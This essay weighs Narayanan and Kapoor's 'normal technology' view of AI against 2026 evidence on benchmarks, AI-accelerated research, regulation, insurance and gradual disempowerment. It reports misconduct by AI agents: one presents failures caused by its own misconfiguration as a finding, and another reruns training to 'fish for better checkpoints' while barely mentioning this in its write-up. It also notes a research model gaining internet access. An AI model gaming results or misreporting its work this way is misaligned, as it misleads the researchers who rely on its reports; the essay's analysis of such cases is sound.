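Narayanan and Kapoor's more general complaint is that benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, but it is a poor measure of the ability to practise law. A model is easier to score on sorting legal requests by subject, which has right answers, than on preparing court filings, where good lawyers disagree about strategy. Yet automating filings would change the profession far more. The same problem affects forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

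Their alternative is to build the application and have professionals use it in realistic conditions. Researchers sometimes call such tests open-world evaluation. The tasks are long and messy, as real ones are, and people judge the results. These tests are slow and expensive, and another group can't easily repeat them.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and Epoch would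 have rejected or revised every piece of work.

In one of the failures, the agent didn't notice its own error. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Checking each step more carefully would not have helped, because the agent had misinterpreted the results.

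Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in November either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, yet the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. This is a clear example of the construct-validity problem. The results also give some support to the other side. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Hong and colleagues had also already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Employers don't notice this kind of progress until a model can do a task to their standard, and then they hand the task over.

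METR found a similar divide when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is more enthusiastic but reaches a similar view. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the newest models "almost" artificial general intelligence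 and finds that their remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer involve simple errors.

### Forecasting, persuasion and the personal assistant

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting. That prediction still stands, though perhaps not for long. By May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with human forecasters, had found that models beat the median member of the public but not superforecasters. It put the remaining gap at about 20%, roughly a year of progress at recent rates, and projected parity by mid-2027. Parity alone would not refute the prediction. The real test is whether the models level off after reaching parity, as they should if the best humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee.

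Narayanan and Kapoor also left themselves a way to discount a machine's win at forecasting. They admit in the essay that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting, which is the failure to give a 70% chance to things that happen 70% of the time. Forecasting scores depend heavily on calibration. If a machine won on calibration alone, it would have beaten the humans by any ordinary standard, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say it had not beaten them in the sense they meant.

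Most of the evidence on persuasion doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be better than skilled human manipulators at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a 2025 experiment, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than human debaters. But people can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interests. Critics also point to suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths are a grave reason to worry about the products, but they can't show that AI is better at such persuasion than a skilled human manipulator.

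Narayanan told EFF that no "magic piece of text" will persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. He is probably right about a single text, but a chatbot can talk to someone every day for months without losing patience. The essay lists limited patience as a minor human weakness. If persuasion depends mostly on patience, that weakness matters more than the essay implies.

In an interview with Asterisk magazine, Narayanan reportedly set a stricter test, saying he would change his view if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. By late 2026 companies were selling something that resembled one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, organises calendars and drafts summaries in a user's email. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. ORGWorld tested 18 models on simulated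 nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

A busy person wouldn't accept that an assistant works out of the box if it fails on three days out of ten. But these results come from benchmarks, and the tasks are probably harder than most people's errands, so by Narayanan's own principles they can't settle whether the condition is met. It seems unmet, though the gap is shrinking quickly.

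### Can AI speed up AI research?

The two camps disagree most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The essay allows that it may be possible but expects AI's role in research to grow gradually. It also suggests that AI research may be getting stuck on established ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers publish a great many papers, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade.

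The AI Futures Project calls this its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 it expected a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. It argues that slow diffusion hardly matters inside an AI company, which faces little regulation, has staff who are unusually good at using AI, and can use its newest model immediately. It agrees that growth will be gradual in the sense of having no jumps, but argues that it could still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

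The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that more computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that the finding is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

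The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Because it comes from benchmark scores, what Narayanan and Kapoor say about construct validity applies to it. METR had other evidence that it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the doubling matters more than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses it to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half, and the total doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply three times as much progress. Cotra allows for two to three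 times. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, her very uncertain estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. She says that if faster research keeps producing further speed-ups, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

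It is hard to believe that AI would make researchers ten times as fast. If it gave no help with a tenth of their work, they could be at most ten times as fast even if it did the rest instantly. So AI would have to help with nearly everything, including choosing what to try next, which it does poorly in public tests.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. It repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance.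 In its notes it described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably memorised the human method still couldn't fully match it.

Both results can be right. Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than the two Epoch tested, and AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. I expect that arrangement to produce something like METR's doubling, or the lower figure of 1.4, without a runaway loop. But Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

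The proofs of famous open mathematics problems that AI produced in 2026 fit the essay's contrast between AlphaZero and self-driving cars quite well. A computer can easily check a proof and a wrong one hurts nobody, so a system can try and fail as often as it likes, as AlphaZero did at chess. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works best where software can check the result, and Newsroom America notes that this has driven the gains in both coding and mathematics. But a lot of AI research is also closer to chess than to driving, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Experiments cost money and choosing a direction takes judgement, but a failed training run kills no one, and researchers get a score within hours or days. The contrast therefore gives little reason to expect AI research to progress as slowly as self-driving cars have.

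Narayanan has moved some way towards accepting this. In 2025 he and Kapoor held that their argument would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but says that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His reasons are that diffusion is slow and that, as automated work gets cheaper, people move to tasks that machines don't yet do.

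The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could remove the obstacles to diffusion, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That would require influence over governments, and the original dispute is about whether people would let an AI acquire that kind of power.

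## Does competition reward handing control to AI?

People might give AI that kind of power even if no AI system sought it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and this has pushed them towards public education and voting rights. States that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits might do the same.

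Companies and states that replace people with AI gain an advantage over those that refuse. Nobody has to intend the outcome, and it can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If governments share out the wealth that AI produces, for example, citizens come to depend on governments that no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value people forgo by obeying a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it.

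Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the same pressure in evolutionary terms. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions spread faster than others. Hendrycks bases this on the Price equation, which, for a trait that passes on unchanged, reduces to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 for a company that runs AI with little oversight and 0 for a careful one, *z̄* is the careless companies' share of the industry, *w* is the factor by which a company grows in a year, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Suppose each kind starts with half the industry, and the careless companies grow by 10% a year while the careful ones grow by 5%. The covariance is 0.0125 and *w̄* is 1.075, so the careless share rises by about 1.2 percentage points in the first year. After 50 years it would be about 91%.

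*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can't object on that ground, since they also expect capabilities to keep increasing. They instead dispute the sign of the covariance in the equation. They think careless companies will usually grow more slowly, either because their mistakes lose them business or because regulators penalize them.

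### How a race to the bottom ends

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation as well as the market. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls races to the bottom extremely common in history, citing garment factories, meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. Companies in these industries cut safety because other people bore the harm from accidents. Customers and workers could rarely judge how safe a company was, so careful companies got little reward. Regulators can end such a race by making unsafe practices cost a company more than they save. They can inspect how companies work, make them pay for harm, or require labels and certificates that let customers compare them.

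In the early 19th century, American steamboat captains could arrive sooner by running their boilers at higher pressure, and passengers couldn't tell whether a boiler would hold. Explosions killed many of them. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, but enforcement was weak and the explosions continued. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests for boilers and licences for engineers and pilots, and set up a stronger federal inspection service. Deaths from explosions fell, although the *Sultana* blew up in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people.

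The steamboat case supports the argument, but effective regulation came more than three decades after the first deadly explosions. A society can survive such a delay if each accident does limited damage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a careless company's eventual failure would be little comfort if the company were large enough to take civilisation down with it. They propose preventing any one company from gaining that much power.

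### Four self-driving companies

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. In April 2025 they compared four companies. Waymo had a reputation for caution, the best safety results and the strongest position in the market. Cruise had expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was about to shut down. Uber had sold its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla, which critics often accused of using its customers as test drivers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor left its fate open. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes.

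Four companies are too few for the correlation between safety and success to show much. Even if safety had no effect, the safest of the four would be the most successful one time in four, and Waymo also had an early start and Alphabet's money. Cruise is better evidence because Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the mechanism. It fell behind largely because a regulator's decision took away its licence in California. Their clearest evidence that safety affects success therefore depends on regulation, though they describe regulation's role in the industry as "small but helpful".

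The other two companies fit the pattern less easily. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, so lawsuits and scrutiny had not kept it out of the market. Uber returned to the business through partners. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broker Marsh and a Lloyd's syndicate announced an insurance programme for autonomous vehicles on Uber's behalf in March 2026.

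In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in which they drove into closed highway construction zones (Popa, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, 2026). On 11 November California barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

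Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, although California's order applied only within the state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered freeway rides. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles to correct how they behave in closed lanes and respond to police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

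Regulators restricted Waymo, the market leader, over incidents in which nobody was hurt, and the company did more than they required. Narayanan and Kapoor say the system should work this way. It is less clear that the market punished Waymo, since its second recall covered several hundred more vehicles than the first, which suggests that its fleet kept growing in between.

Robotaxis are also unusually easy to regulate. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, notes that companies run them in fleets, and a few fleet owners can follow complex rules more easily than tens of millions of drivers can. Regulators already require more incident reports and insurance from these companies than from ordinary motorists. But the article warns that new rules become harder to impose once a technology is popular. Uber's ride-hailing business, for example, expanded before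 cities could enforce their existing rules.

### When the harm is hard to trace

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily. Critics blame these algorithms for many social problems, but companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act. When a car hits someone, investigators can usually find out why, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to show that a social media feed made a teenager depressed, and researchers still disagree about such effects. Road safety standards have also had a century to develop. In the car's early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

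The comparison suggests that competition favours human control only if people can trace harm to the product, the company bears the cost, and regulators have time to act before the product becomes too widespread to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to provide that time. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but many doctors and lawyers have since started using chatbots at work, often lightly. If a chatbot contributes to a slightly worse diagnosis, the harm may be as hard to trace as the harm from a feed.

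Companies have less financial reason to keep a safeguard when victims can't trace accidents to them. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so a company that always pays for its accidents should keep it. If victims can trace only one accident in ten to the company, the safeguard saves the company $5 million a year on average, and the company makes more money without the safeguard.

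Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, because a company that a disaster would bankrupt loses nothing more if the disaster is larger. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether leading AI developers would be judgment-proof if courts found them liable for about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover.

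Insurers could enforce caution before an accident happens, by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. One specialist insurer, AIUC, already links its cover for AI agents to an audit. To see how far this market extends, Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position on 461 of the possible combinations:

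| Insurers' public position | Share of the 461 combinations |
|---|---|
| The product covers the threat | 52.7% |
| The wording leaves it unclear | 27.5% |
| The policy excludes the threat | 19.7% |

The first figure is an upper limit, because Leung and colleagues counted what insurers advertise, and a contract may cover less. Hallucinations, which are false statements by a model, have some of the widest cover. But Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses if one widely used AI model fails and harms many companies' customers at once. Insurance works when losses are mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers can pay for the few who claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is optimistic about insuring most AI agents, but calls catastrophes caused by the most advanced ones "all but uninsurable" in conventional private markets.

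Insurers are therefore starting to price the risk of the everyday errors that matter most to Narayanan and Kapoor's business argument, but they offer little protection against the failures that most worry AI safety researchers. Excluding a failure from coverage can still encourage caution, because the company then has to bear the loss itself, but this incentive is limited because the company can't lose more than its assets.

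### Does lighter oversight survive?

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that having a person approve every AI decision may be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They hope that lighter oversight, such as audits and monitoring, will do better. Lighter oversight costs less, which reduces a careful company's disadvantage. But a company that audits its AI monthly still competes with one that audits yearly, and it will keep the monthly audits only if the errors they catch are costly enough.

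Companies learn this lesson quickly when errors are frequent, but they may learn the opposite when errors are rare. Hendrycks expects people to check AI carefully at first and then stop after months or years with nothing to correct. The software company that He and colleagues studied had cut human review of its code without any rise in reversed changes. That may have been sensible, but a company slowly accumulating rare, serious errors would see the same figures. Inspectors have an advantage over the market here because they can demand a safeguard before anyone has needed it.

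Gradual disempowerment is harder to answer this way. Suppose a company replaces its managers with AI that makes excellent decisions. The managers lose influence, but no accident has happened and nobody can sue over a defective product. Liability, safety inspections and insurance mainly address harm from failures, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose influence even when AI works well.

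Narayanan and Kapoor list related dangers among the risks of normal AI, including inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding. They consider these far more important than catastrophic misalignment if their thesis is right, but doubt that they could threaten humanity's existence. Their best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is their prediction that people will move into overseeing AI. If people do, companies and governments will still need them. Low unemployment in 2026 is consistent with this prediction, but it is weak evidence about a future in which AI can replace people at nearly everything, including oversight.

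### Competition between states

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents with poorly regulated AI would mostly harm the country that allowed them, so a government has no obvious reason to lower its standards just because another has. They compare AI to nuclear power. There was no race to build reactors like the one to build nuclear weapons, and local safety fears severely limited the industry in many places. They admit that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win. In 2025 they saw the US and China competing to develop models, but no similar rush to adopt AI carelessly.

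Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that this rivalry had not clearly slowed regulation, citing the 700 AI-related bills that US state legislatures considered in 2024. The AI Futures Project considers that number misleading. It suspects the count includes, for example, education bills that set aside a little money to teach people about AI. In its 2025 reply, it said that no law aimed at catastrophic misalignment had passed.

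The essay excludes military AI, which is the larger gap in its argument. The AI Futures Project says no answer about arms races is complete without it. The US military depends on models from civilian companies, so a government that fears falling behind China may be reluctant to restrain those companies. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, earlier than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. In November 2026 the Pentagon was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes.

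These plans show strong demand for military AI, but not that commanders will give up control of it. An army has good reason to want weapons that obey. But it may also face an enemy whose systems react faster than a person can approve a shot, and it could then lose by waiting for human approval. Reactor operators face no such enemy, so the comparison with nuclear power offers little reassurance about war.

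Even in peacetime, the comparison covers only accidents. Kulveit and colleagues also expect states to compete through economic growth and efficient administration. A country that grew more slowly because it kept people in charge would see the effect every year, but one that handed control to AI might take decades to notice how much influence its citizens had lost.

### What AI companies did in 2026

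The AI Futures Project also counts AI companies among the adopters that matter most, and in 2026 some of them slowed down. OpenAI twice paused part of its work on training models, the second time after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. These decisions fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a company has its own reasons not to sell a poorly controlled product. But the pauses lasted only about two weeks each, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could wait for a year while its competitors continued.

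Many people in the industry seem to think a company could not slow down alone without much disadvantage. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for laws that would require outside testing and allow the government to block risky training. If one company could slow down without much disadvantage, it would have less need for a law that also bound its competitors.

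Large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, so such appeals are not clear evidence of a trap. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Still, the request for common rules is what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's history of races to the bottom. The difficulty for them is that they wanted regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, while Amodei's plan would also cover training, where OpenAI had its trouble.
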